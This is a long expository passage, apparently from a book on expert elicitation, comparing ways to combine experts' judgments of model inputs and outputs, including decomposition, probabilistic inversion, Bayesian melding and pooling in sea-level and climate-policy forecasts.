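In every procedure so far, the experts judge a model's inputs and the model computes the output. This works best when the experts know the inputs better than the output. But a ward manager may know roughly how many flu patients arrive in a bad winter and have no idea of the transmission rate that an epidemic model needs. An analyst could ask such experts for the outcome directly, infer the inputs from their judgments of the outcome, or ask about both and combine the answers.

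### When splitting a question helps

Running a model on experts' estimates of its inputs is a form of decomposition, which means splitting a hard question into parts, estimating the parts and recombining them. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid camera and so on, and the answer followed from these estimates.

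The researchers measured error as a factor, so answers five times too high and five times too low both count as 5. Splitting gave a larger median error in only one of 13 comparisons. Splitting helped most with the hardest questions. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in a year, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. For the number of families in the country, which most students could guess well, splitting made almost no difference.

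Students who estimated how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools sent in for a radio contest were still far off after the question was split into parts. The answer was 66.5 million. Splitting cut the median error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another. One of the parts was the average number of cards per participant, which the students making the estimates probably found as hard to imagine as the total.

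MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, investigated when splitting fails. They recruited 280 people and used ten questions, six with answers in the millions or billions and four with answers of about 4,000 or less. The table shows the typical error factor (the geometric mean) for seven of the questions.

| Quantity | True value | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
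| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities but increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong had found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 1988 study by MacGregor and colleagues. Splitting cut the median error from a factor of 99.3 to 3.0 for six large quantities on which people disagreed widely, but raised the error from 1.8 to 2.3 for five more familiar quantities.

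According to MacGregor and Armstrong, splitting an estimate into parts works when the total is hard to estimate, people know the parts better than the total, and errors in the parts don't tend to go in the same direction. If someone overestimates each of two parts by 20%, the product is 44% too high. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet these conditions because people's answers varied as much for each part as for the total.

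These experiments help an analyst decide whether to ask about inputs or outputs, but not when to pool. If a calculation only multiplies its inputs, taking the geometric mean of people's estimates for each input and then multiplying gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean of their products.

### Splitting by scenario

Experts can also split a question by scenario. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) describes this method, in which the forecaster estimates the outcome under each of several conditions, then averages the estimates, weighting each by the probability of its condition. In *Don Kleinmuntz*, the University of Illinois outlines a research project on when this kind of averaging makes judgments more consistent even though each one contains errors.

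Suppose every probability an expert states has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, whether the expert judges an event directly or in parts. There are two equally likely scenarios, and the event has a probability of 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. In this example, averaging over the scenarios reduces the standard deviation to about 8.1 points, because errors in the two conditional judgments partly cancel.

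If one scenario has a probability of 0.9, the error is 9.9 points, so splitting gains almost nothing. If the scenarios are equally likely but the event's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the error rises to 11.4 points, because any error in the scenarios' probabilities now causes an error almost as large in the forecast. Splitting would still help in that case if experts judged near-certain events more accurately than uncertain ones.

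### A wrong model or an unaided guess

In the decomposition experiments, the formula connecting the parts was mostly true by definition. For example, the number of families is the population living in families divided by the average family size, so someone who knew both parts would get the right answer. A simulation model can give a wrong answer even when its inputs are correct.

Suppose an expert correctly says that a quantity is growing by 20% a year. The compound-growth model from earlier predicts that it will be 6.19 times as large in ten years. But if growth slows by two percentage points each year, it will be only 2.80 times as large. An expert who has watched similar quantities level off might have said "about three" if asked directly. Pooling the experts' growth rates before the model runs, or the resulting forecasts afterwards, can't correct this error, because every run uses the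 same faulty model.

On the other hand, an expert who judges the outcome directly has to combine everything in their head, and the experiments show that people can do this very badly when the numbers are unfamiliar. The choice therefore depends on whether the combined error from the model and its inputs is likely to be larger than the error in an unaided guess. Past cases with known outcomes are the best evidence. Without them, an analyst can at least ask whether the experts have seen outcomes of this kind before, and whether the model's structure is well established.

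### Working backwards from what experts can observe

The joint European and US nuclear studies asked experts only about measurable quantities. Analysts then used the answers to infer the unobservable coefficients in the two accident models, Europe's COSYMA and the American MACCS. Cooke (2012), in *Uncertainty Analysis Comes to Integrated Assessment Models for Climate Change…and Conversely*, explains how, using the sideways spread of a radioactive plume as an example.

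The models describe the spread with a power law, σ(x) = A x^B, where x is the distance downwind and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the concentration across the wind. A and B are inputs to the models, but an expert has no reason to hold a view about their values. Cooke remarks that nobody believes the simple power law. The experts could judge the spread itself, using whatever theories or data they liked.

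The analysts then used probabilistic inversion, which finds a distribution for the inputs that reproduces the experts' judgments of the outputs:

1. Each expert gives percentiles for the spread at 500 metres, 1 kilometre and 5 kilometres.
2. The analyst pools the experts' distributions at each distance and reads off the pooled percentiles.
3. A computer draws a large number of pairs of A and B from a deliberately broad distribution, gives each pair the same weight, and calculates the spread at all three distances.
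4. The computer adjusts the weights to match the pooled percentiles at 500 metres. If only 30% of the weight is on pairs that put the spread below the pooled median, it multiplies those pairs' weights by 0.5/0.3 and the other pairs' weights by 0.5/0.7. It treats the other percentiles in the same way.
5. It repeats the adjustment at 1 kilometre and 5 kilometres. Each adjustment disturbs the previous ones, so the computer goes round again until the weights settle.
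6. Drawing pairs according to their final weights gives a joint distribution for A and B, including the dependence between them.

If some set of weights matches every percentile, this procedure finds the one that adds the least information to the starting distribution. If no distribution for A and B comes close to matching the percentiles, the analyst advises the modeller to change the model, because the current one can't represent what the experts believe.

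Matching percentiles doesn't guarantee that the means match. Cooke also inverts a formula for the discount rate, ρ + ηG, where G is the growth rate of consumption and ρ and η are the unknown inputs. The target distributions have means of 2.5, 3 and 5 for growth rates of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Because the formula is linear in G, the middle mean would have to be 3.75, the average of the other two, so no distribution of ρ and η can reproduce all three targets. Yet after 100 cycles the computer had closely matched five percentiles of each target. A client who needs the mean forecast should therefore check it separately.

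### Pooling before or after the inversion

The analysts could have inverted each expert's distributions and then pooled the results. Cooke writes that they pooled first to save labour, and that the pooled distributions may have an adequate inversion even when some individual experts' distributions do not.

The order of inverting and pooling can change the forecast. Suppose expert 1 is certain that the spread is 40 metres at a distance of 500 metres and 200 metres at 5 kilometres, while expert 2 is certain of 80 and 400 metres. Under the power law, the spread at 50 kilometres is the square of the spread at 5 kilometres, divided by the spread at 500 metres. That gives 1,000 metres for expert 1 and 2,000 for expert 2. If the analyst inverts each expert's judgments first and then pools with equal weights, 1,000 and 2,000 metres remain the only possible values, and their mean is 1,500.

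If the analyst pools first, the computer has to put half the weight on 40 metres and half on 80 at the shorter distance, and half on 200 and half on 400 at the longer one. Those targets don't link the 40 with the 200. If the starting distribution favours none of the four combinations, each gets a quarter of the weight. The spread at 50 kilometres can then also be 500 or 4,000 metres, and the mean rises to 1,875. Both methods reproduce the pooled judgments exactly at the two distances the experts considered, so checking the fit there wouldn't reveal the difference.

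The inputs to the earlier uncertainty analyses had come mostly from the people who built the models. Cooke compares the ranges from developers at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre with those from the equally weighted expert panels:

| Quantity | 95th percentile divided by 5th, Karlsruhe | 95th percentile divided by 5th, expert panels |
|---|---|---|
| Peak concentration 10 km downwind | 3 | 174 |
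| Sideways spread 10 km downwind | 1.46 | 11.7 |
| Speed at which dry particles settle | 30 | 300 |

The comparison doesn't prove that the wider ranges were right, and part of their width comes from disagreement within the panels. But the equally weighted pools had acceptable accuracy scores in most panels that answered seed questions. Only six of the 40 individual experts tested had scores above 0.05.

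### Two judgments of the same output

Probabilistic inversion assumes that experts have nothing to add about the inputs, but sometimes they know something about both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a biologist may have a view on how quickly whales reproduce and a separate view, based on sightings, on how many there are.

Bayesian synthesis, an early method for using knowledge about both the inputs and the output, started with one distribution for the inputs and another for the output, then kept only the combinations that satisfied the model. Critics in the 1990s showed that the method was subject to the Borel paradox, in which the answer depends on how the analyst writes the same condition.

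In the model y = x², for example, an expert might think x is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2 and, separately, that y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5. A computer can draw x and y independently and keep the pairs that nearly satisfy the model. If it keeps pairs with y within 0.01 of x², x is above 1.5 in half of them, but if it keeps pairs with y within 1% of x², the share is 66%, because the 1% margin is wider when x² is larger. The two answers still differ however small the margins are. The event "y is exactly x²" has zero probability, so knowing that it happened isn't enough to determine the probabilities for x.

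### Bayesian melding

David Poole and Adrian Raftery proposed Bayesian melding in 2000 to avoid this problem. Let θ be the inputs, M the model and φ = M(θ) the output. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on draws from the input distribution q₁(θ). The results form the induced distribution of the output, q₁*(φ).
2. Combine the induced distribution with the direct judgment of the output, q₂(φ), in a logarithmic pool: q̃(φ) ∝ q₁*(φ)^α × q₂(φ)^(1−α). The weight α is between 0 and 1.
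3. Carry the result back to the inputs: q̃(θ) = q₁(θ) × q̃(M(θ)) / q₁*(M(θ)).

The last formula scales the probability of each set of inputs by the same factor as the probability of its output. Two sets of inputs that produce the same output keep their relative probabilities, because the direct judgment concerns only the output. The analyst can then update the melded distribution with data about the inputs, the output or both.

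Melding avoids the paradox because it pools two distributions for the same quantity, and the result of a logarithmic pool doesn't depend on the scale used for that quantity. In the example with y = x², melding with α = ½ gives a 54% probability that x is above 1.5, whether the analyst pools distributions for y or for its square root.

A project with two independent costs illustrates the steps. The first cost has a normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 3, and the second has mean 60 and standard deviation 4. The induced distribution for the total therefore has mean 100 and standard deviation 5. Someone who has managed similar projects directly gives the total a normal distribution with mean 120 and standard deviation 10.

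With α = ½, the precision (one divided by the variance) of the pooled total is ½ × 1/25 + ½ × 1/100 = 0.025, so its standard deviation is 6.3. The pooled mean is

(½ × 100/25 + ½ × 120/100) / 0.025 = 104

The mean of the pooled total stays closer to the model's 100 because the induced distribution is narrower. Carrying the result back to the inputs raises the mean of the first cost to 41.4 and that of the second to 62.6. The second rises more because it was more uncertain. The two costs also become correlated, at 0.22, because the pooled total varies more than the sum of the original independent costs.

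Multiplicative pooling, which drops the exponents, would keep the mean at 104 but reduce the standard deviation to 4.5. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (Goudie and colleagues, 2016), which extends melding to combinations of several statistical models, calls this kind of pooling arguably the least intuitive, because the combined distribution is so concentrated.

### Counting bowhead whales

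Poole and Raftery applied melding to the bowhead whales that Alaska Native communities hunt for subsistence under quotas. Their population model starts with an initial number of whales, then each year subtracts the whales killed and adds growth, which slows as the population approaches its initial size. The two uncertain inputs are the initial population and the maximum sustainable yield rate, which measures how heavily people can hunt the whales without driving their numbers down.

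The outputs were the population in 1993 and its average growth rate since 1978. Biologists had independent estimates of the 1993 population, which provided a distribution for that output that didn't rely on the model. Poole and Raftery melded it with the induced distribution and then updated the result on data. They set α to ½ because the same experts had assessed both distributions, although from different evidence, so they had no reason to think either source was more reliable.

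de Carvalho and colleagues repeated the analysis but treated α as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After updating on the data, the mean of α was 0.40, but its 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.91. The weight hardly mattered. Even setting α to 0 or 1, which ignores one of the two distributions, barely changed the estimates of the whale population.

### Choosing the melding weight

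The right weight depends partly on what the direct judgment contains. In *Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding* (Alkema, Raftery and Clark, 2007), experts set limits on the plausible outputs of an epidemic model. The direct distribution was flat within those limits, so the researchers set α just below 1. The pooled distribution then excludes outputs outside the limits but is otherwise almost identical to the induced distribution.

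The direct distribution doesn't have to come from an expert. *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models* (2015) combines a model of one household's electricity use with information from a source such as a national survey. Here, the weight reflects how typical the analyst expects the household to be.

In many applications the analyst still has to choose the weight by judgment, as *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding* (2021) acknowledges. De Carvalho and colleagues show that estimating it from data can mislead when the data are few. In one of their examples, five experts estimate a probability whose true value is 0.5, and the data are five successes in ten trials. Weighting the experts by how well they predicted the data gives 71% of the weight to the one whose mean is 0.5. Yet the pooled mean is 0.31, because two experts with low estimates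 gave much narrower distributions, which have more influence in a logarithmic pool.

For the same reason, α = ½ doesn't give the two sources equal influence. In the cost example, the pooled mean moved only a fifth of the way from the model's forecast to the direct one.

### When the two forecasts clash

Before melding, an analyst should compare the direct forecast with the model's forecast. In the cost example, the two means are 20 apart. If the two forecasts' errors are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is √(25 + 100), or 11.2, so a gap of 20 is not very surprising. If the project manager had said 150, the gap would have been about 4.5 standard deviations.

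Melding would hide that conflict. The pooled distribution would have a mean of 110 and the same standard deviation as before, 6.3, despite the wider disagreement. It would give very little probability to totals near 150, so a reader could not tell that anyone had expected such a total. Goudie and colleagues advise against melding when the distributions conflict substantially.

If the model's output differs greatly from the experts' direct judgment, then the model, its inputs or the judgment is wrong, or the two estimates describe different situations. The decomposition experiments suggest doubting the direct judgment when the output is a huge, unfamiliar number. If the experts regularly see such outcomes, the model is more suspect. Asking them why they expect a higher total may reveal a cost that the model leaves out.

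For example, De Carvalho and colleagues wanted to estimate R₀ for an influenza outbreak at an English boarding school in 1978. R₀ is the average number of people one infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. They gave the model's transmission and recovery rates very broad distributions. They based the direct distribution of R₀ on a review of past flu outbreaks, which implied a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.0.

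The school's outbreak was much faster, infecting 512 of 763 boys. Ignoring the review (α = 1) gave an R₀ estimate of 3.0. Setting α to ½ gave the lowest estimate and predicted too few infections. When the researchers estimated α from the data, its mean was 0.77, and the R₀ estimate fell between the other two.

Raising α helped mainly by widening the pooled distribution. Before the outbreak data are included, α = ½ implies a 95% interval for R₀ of about 0.9 to 2.3, and α = 0.77 implies one of about 0.8 to 2.8. The distribution's centre stays near 1.5. An adjustable weight therefore reduces the damage from a clash but doesn't explain why the clash occurred. The likely reason is that the boys had never encountered the strain, so ordinary flu seasons were a poor guide.

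With several experts, the analyst should compare each expert's direct judgment with the model's forecast from that expert's inputs before pooling. Suppose expert 1's inputs imply a total of 80 and expert 2's imply 120, but expert 1 directly judges the total to be 120 and expert 2 judges it to be 80. With equal weights, the linear pool of the model's forecasts and the linear pool of the direct judgments both put probability one half on each total. The panel therefore appears to agree perfectly with the model, even though each expert's direct judgment differs by 40 from the forecast based on that expert's inputs.

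## When should each expert's forecast be kept separate?

In that example, pooling hid a conflict between each expert's two judgments. Some analysts avoid this problem by publishing each expert's forecast separately. A pooled forecast of sea-level rise prompted a dispute about this in the journal *Climatic Change* in 1996.

### Twenty reviewers and one forecast

In *The Risk of Sea Level Rise*, written for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Titus and Narayanan (1996) wanted to tell coastal engineers how likely the sea was to rise by any given amount. They linked models of greenhouse gases, ocean warming and melting ice, which had 35 uncertain parameters. They then asked twenty researchers for probability distributions for the parameters in their own fields.

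For each simulation, the computer picked one reviewer each for climate, polar snowfall and Antarctic ice, and took all of a field's parameters from that field's reviewer. Reviewers within a field had equal weights. This amounts to joint pooling within each field. Titus and Narayanan chose this method because each reviewer's answers fitted together. For example, reviewers who expected the deep ocean circulation to weaken generally expected less warming in Greenland.

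The pooled forecast in Titus and Narayanan's *The Probability of Sea Level Rise* (1995) had a median rise of 34 centimetres by 2100 from climate change, with a 1% chance of 104 centimetres or more. It gave a one in 40 chance of a three-metre rise by 2200, but the results for individual climate reviewers' assumptions were very different. Three reviewers' assumptions each implied a 7% chance of three metres by 2200, and two others' implied 1%. Robert Balling expected greenhouse gases to cause little warming, and his assumptions implied only a 1% chance of even 90 centimetres. There were eight sets of climate assumptions, so the first three reviewers contributed 3 × 7%/8, or about 2.6 percentage points, which is essentially all of the pooled one in 40.

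### The share of experts who hold a view

In the same issue, Keith (1996) criticised the pooled forecast in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, objecting that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. Balling had an eighth of the weight because Titus and Narayanan had deliberately invited someone from a group that earlier assessments left out. Including him lowered the median for 2100 by about 4 centimetres. Inviting a second sceptic would have lowered it further without any new evidence about the climate.

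Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University refereed the paper and published a comment, *Uncertainties in global climate change estimates* (1996), alongside it. According to Titus and Narayanan, she wanted more rounds of discussion, and weights on models and parameter values instead of on people. She argued that after those rounds, Titus and Narayanan should have either chosen the distributions themselves or reported only each reviewer's individual results. She recommended against publication unless they removed the pooled forecast. The editor let them keep it if they described the disagreement and put the pooled results in a separate section.

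Titus and Narayanan's reply to her also answers much of Keith's argument. They conceded that the forecast depended on whom they invited. But they argued that anyone who weights models implicitly weights the people who favour them, and that weighting reviewers equally is optimal if each has the same amount of independent information. Because they were not climate scientists, they also felt unable to call a model more or less likely than its support among scientists implied. They therefore considered weighting by support a "reasonable, if imperfect, compromise".

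The condition about independent information is hard to meet. Seven of the eight sets of climate assumptions used the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a convention dating from 1979. If the reviewers had mostly adopted the convention, their agreement was much weaker evidence than seven separate findings. Keith's objection is a reason to show how the forecast changes with the weights, which requires the separate results, though it doesn't provide better weights.

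### Averaging parameters and averaging models

Keith also argued that an analyst can safely average experts' estimates of a model's parameters, but can't average models that describe the world in incompatible ways. However, averaging parameters isn't always safe. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks of strength f raise this to 1.2/(1 − f). An expert who puts f at 0.2 expects 1.5°C of warming, and one who puts it at 0.73 expects 4.5°C. Averaging their warming estimates gives 3°C, while putting their average f into the formula gives 2.25°C, which is another Jensen gap.

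A parameter's meaning can also depend on the rest of an expert's model. In the ocean model that Titus and Narayanan used, one parameter is the warming of newly formed deep water as a fraction of global warming. Earlier assessments set it to 1 and kept the circulation constant, partly because the deep ocean should eventually warm as much as the surface. But the deep ocean can also warm that much if the fraction is low and the circulation slows.

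Pairing a fraction of 0.2 with a constant circulation reduces the ocean's thermal expansion by 25% to 33%. Even a gradual slowdown of the circulation more than offsets that reduction. Two reviewers favoured a low fraction with a constant circulation, but an analyst who pools each parameter separately would create that pairing even if nobody believed it.

The distortion can be larger when experts use different equations. Suppose expert 1 expects compound growth of 10% a year, which gives a ten-year multiple of 2.59. Expert 2 uses a logistic model, in which growth would be 30% a year if nothing limited it but slows as the quantity approaches three times its starting size. This model gives a multiple of 3/(1 + 2e^(−3)), or 2.73, so the two forecasts are close. Averaging the experts' growth rates gives 20%, which produces a multiple of 6.19 in the first model and 2.36 in the second, both outside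 the range of the experts' own forecasts.

Running each expert's own model and then taking a linear pool of the forecasts avoids this error. Keith's objection to averaging models doesn't apply either, because the pool doesn't blend the two sets of equations. But the pool still needs weights, so his objection to treating shares of experts as probabilities remains.

Disagreement about a model's structure can also become an input. Titus and Narayanan's reviewers assigned probabilities to eight models of how the Antarctic ice sheet would respond to melting ice shelves. Robert Bindschadler put 60% on a model in which the ice sheet eventually shrinks in proportion to the shelves, while Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper put 100% on one in which the ice sheet responds only slightly. This method works only for models the analyst can write down. Titus and Narayanan used a single model of the carbon cycle,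 and acknowledged that this understated the uncertainty about future carbon dioxide.

### Morgan's advice

Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University has interviewed experts on climate and energy for decades. In *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (2003), he writes that uncertainty about a model's form is often more important than uncertainty about its coefficients. If analysts can list all the possible models, he recommends analysing each one separately and then combining the results. If they can't assign probabilities to the models, they can at least find the range of possible outcomes.

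In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk that draws on his article *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan says it is generally better to display the range of experts' judgments than to combine them. If experts have very different models of the underlying science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. He also says analysts should definitely not combine experts' distributions if the result will feed a non-linear model.

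This last rule is sound for input-by-input pooling, logarithmic pools and averaged quantiles. It is too strict for a linear pool of whole joint distributions, which gives the same forecast as late pooling whenever the experts share a model. Combining is therefore easiest to defend when the experts accept the same model, or when they judged the final answer directly.

When experts don't share a model, an analyst can carry each expert's judgments through to the decision separately and see whether the recommendation changes. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests the same approach for experts whose values and attitudes to risk differ. It treats large differences as potentially useful because they may reveal different schools of thought.

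Keeping forecasts separate can also reveal disagreements about the direction of an effect. The US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) describes interviews in which all but one of the climate experts broadly agreed about how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. But they disagreed about whether the temperature difference between the poles and the equator would grow or shrink. Averaging a large increase and a large decrease would suggest little change, even if none of the experts expects that.

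Consensus can also make a field look more certain than its members are. CCSP compared 24 experts' judgments of how aerosols affect the climate with the range published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Thirteen experts gave 5th percentiles below the range, and seven gave 95th percentiles above it. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan advises the IPCC to question its authors individually before they start work on a joint judgment.

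### Representing a scientific community

Earthquake engineers approached the problem of who is on the panel differently. In the 1990s, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) wrote guidance for estimating how often strong shaking will hit a site, such as a nuclear plant. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) summarise it in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*. The committee had found that disagreements between earlier studies commonly came from how analysts had used the experts, not from the science.

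SSHAC gives the job of combining judgments to an integrator, usually a team of two or three people. The integrator's task is to represent the range of views that the whole informed scientific community would hold if it could study the question. For the most demanding studies, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The experts examine all the competing models and data together. They act as evaluators, and outside scientists can come in to argue for particular models.
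2. Each expert gives a distribution for their own view.
3. Each expert then estimates the distribution that would represent the whole community.
4. The integrator combines these judgments, with equal weights if the experts are equally informed and credible, and takes responsibility for the result.

Budnitz and colleagues want the experts to agree only that the final distribution represents the community. This is much easier than agreeing about earthquakes, because people on opposite sides of a dispute can still agree about how their field is divided.

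One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would occur throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a 20% weight. But the panel, perhaps including that expert, might agree that only one seismologist in a hundred would take the view seriously, and the integrator could then reduce its weight to 1%. If the other four experts put the probability of such earthquakes at 1%, this would lower the pooled probability from about 21% to about 2%.

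This corrects for who happened to be invited, but the new weight is still the share of experts who hold the view. If the lone seismologist has found something the others missed, 1% is too low. SSHAC offers some protection, because it treats a view as an outlier only if its holder also can't support it with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. The integrator can also abandon fixed weights when they misrepresent the community. A client should still understand that the result describes what informed scientists believe, and that a whole field can be wrong.

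### A climate policy for each expert

An expert's weight is harder to interpret when the experts disagree about values. In a dispute about facts, the weight can stand for the probability that the expert is right, and later measurements may show whether that is so. A weight is closer to a vote when experts disagree about what people owe future generations. Someone who thinks ethical questions have correct answers could still treat the weights as probabilities, but no seed question could test them.

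The discount rate, ρ + ηG, mixes the two kinds of disagreement, as the competing interpretations of Weitzman's survey showed. The growth rate of consumption, G, is a matter of fact, but the other two inputs are largely ethical. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which society gives less weight to well-being just because it comes later, and η measures how much less an extra pound is worth to a richer generation.

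Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, kept the experts' ethical views separate. They put each expert's values of ρ and η from the survey by Drupp and colleagues into an updated version of DICE, a model that finds the climate policy with the greatest total welfare. About three quarters of the experts' views led to policies that met the 2°C target, and about a third to policies that met the 1.5°C target.

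In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues ran the model on the median views instead. The median economist's values, 0.5% for ρ and 1 for η, led to a policy with about 1.4°C of warming by 2100, which meets the 1.5°C target. When the views were run separately, about two thirds led to policies that missed it.

The carbon price also depended on the order. According to CLICCS (2020), a climate research cluster at the University of Hamburg, the median of all the model runs was around $100 a ton in 2020. The run with the median economist's values gave slightly more than $200. The median of each input can describe an unusual combination, as three invented experts show when growth is 2% a year:

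| | ρ | η | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0% | 3 | 6% |
| Expert 2 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Expert 3 | 0% | 1 | 2% |
| Median of the column | 0% | 1 | 5% |

The experts' median discount rate is 5%, but putting their median inputs into the formula gives 2%. Experts 1 and 2 both favour high rates, but for different reasons, and taking the median of each input discards both reasons.

Nesje and colleagues also surveyed 29 philosophers. Their median values were 0.075% for ρ and 1.25 for η, which led to almost the same warming and carbon price as the economists' values. The researchers present this as support from two disciplines for strong climate policy. But the agreement depends on the growth rate of consumption. At 1.7% a year, both pairs of values give a discount rate of 2.2%. If consumption stopped growing, a benefit worth £1 in a hundred years would be worth 61p today at the economists'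 rate of 0.5% and 93p at the philosophers' rate of 0.075%. One philosopher in the survey guessed that growth would be between −2% and 2%.

Pooling numbers can also leave out experts who don't give any. Only 15 of the philosophers gave any numerical answers, although all but one wrote comments. One philosopher thought the discount rate "should be deliberated politically", and another wanted a democratic process for setting it. An economist suggested letting policymakers choose from a set of feasible paths for consumption, temperature and the distribution of income. Separate policy paths fit that suggestion better than a single median, because they show which ethical view leads to which policy.

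### When someone has to decide

Keith also objected that most audiences don't need a pooled forecast. He thought climate analysts too often worked as if for a "benevolent world dictator" who would weigh all the costs and benefits. In practice, many people with different concerns make the decisions. He took difficulty in combining experts' judgments as a sign that analysts should try another kind of analysis.

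Titus and Narayanan partly agreed. They thought low and high projections were probably enough for decisions about cutting emissions, but not for an engineer who has to choose the height of a dike or a court that has to price land that may be lost to the sea. An earlier study of Charleston, South Carolina, had found that larger drainage pipes were worth the cost if the chance of the sea rising a foot within 40 years was more than 30%, but nobody could say whether the chance was that high.

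People who need a probability will supply their own if a report doesn't give one. Titus and Narayanan had seen draft economic studies that gave the highest sea-level scenario probabilities from 5% to 25%. Planners who used only the middle scenario were in effect giving it 100%. Because the reviewers covered different fields, reporting every combination of reviewers would have meant about two hundred distributions. Titus and Narayanan expected users to average these anyway, probably incorrectly. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom Morgan quotes, similarly complained that publishing emissions scenarios without probabilities left policy analysts to work out their own.

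An analyst can sometimes help a client decide without choosing exact weights. Suppose one expert gives the one-foot rise in Charleston a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. With weight w on the first expert, the linear pool is 20% + 40% × w, which exceeds 30% when w is above one quarter. The city only has to judge whether the first expert deserves more than a quarter of the weight. If both experts had given more than 30%, the weights wouldn't affect the decision.

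Checking only which option each expert's forecast favours can miss a good compromise. Suppose expert 1 is sure that the sea will rise a lot and expert 2 is sure that it will barely rise. The table gives each option's total cost, including flood damage, in millions of pounds.

| Option | Sea rises a lot | Sea barely rises | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
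| No wall | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Low wall, raised later if needed | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Expert 1's forecast favours the high wall, and expert 2's favours no wall. But the low wall has the lowest expected cost when the weight on expert 1 is between about 18% and 75%, which includes equal weights. An analyst who compared only the experts' recommendations would have rejected the low wall.

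## How do published forecasts handle the choice, and how much does it matter?

Large forecasts usually chain several calculations, so analysts can keep the experts' disagreement at one stage and lose it at the next. A study of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets is a useful first case because its analysts calculated the total in two ways from the same experts' answers.

### Ice sheets and sea level

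For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned 22 experts at two workshops in 2018, one in Washington and one near London. This is the panel whose performance weights were so unstable when Cooke and colleagues changed three of the seed questions.

The experts judged three processes for each of three ice sheets (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica). Accumulation is the snow that builds up an ice sheet, run-off is the meltwater that leaves its surface, and discharge is the ice that flows into the sea. The experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each process on each ice sheet, at four dates and under two levels of warming, for 72 quantities in all. To calculate sea-level rise, the model only adds each ice sheet's discharge and run-off, subtracts its accumulation, and sums the results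 for the three sheets.

The analysts also asked about dependence, but only for the year 2100 with 5°C of warming, and then applied the answers to every other case. For selected pairs of processes, each expert gave the probability that one would exceed its median if the other exceeded its own, and the same probability for their 95th percentiles. The second question matters because two processes can be almost unrelated in ordinary conditions and still reach extremes together. Dependence matters more when many quantities are added. The experts' briefing note included an example in which ignoring a correlation of just 0.2 between each pair of 500 normally distributed quantities makes the range for their sum about ten times too narrow.

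The supplement describes two procedures. In the first, input-by-input pooling, the analysts take a weighted average of the experts' densities for each process, draw a value for each process independently, and add the values. In the second, late pooling, they build a joint distribution for each expert, work out that expert's distribution for the total, and take a weighted average of those distributions. Joint pooling would give the same result as late pooling because the weights are fixed and the pool is linear. The published forecast used late pooling.

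*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reanalysed the answers for 2100 with 5°C of warming. The table gives the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise in centimetres, excluding what they would add if they kept losing ice at the 2000–2010 rate.

| Procedure | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
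|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes drawn independently, equal weights | 62.3 | 0.2 | 46.1 | 172.8 |
| Processes drawn independently, performance weights | 58.9 | 1.5 | 48.3 | 148.4 |
| Each expert's total with dependence, performance weights | 58.7 | 0.0 | 43.6 | 165.4 |

With performance weights, the two procedures give almost the same mean, as they should for a model that only adds and subtracts. But late pooling with dependence raises the 95th percentile by 17 centimetres and lowers the median by about 5 centimetres. The chance that the ice sheets alone add more than two metres rises from 1% to 4.8%. A flood barrier designed to withstand all but the worst 1% of outcomes would have to allow for about 2.6 metres from the ice sheets instead of 2.

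The published standard deviations allow a rough check on the first procedure. For the eight processes that Kurowicka and colleagues list, they are 6.4, 17.7, 5.4, 10.3, 23.3, 10.1, 31.0 and 5.1 centimetres. If the pooled processes are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is

√(6.4² + 17.7² + 5.4² + 10.3² + 23.3² + 10.1² + 31.0² + 5.1²) = 46.1

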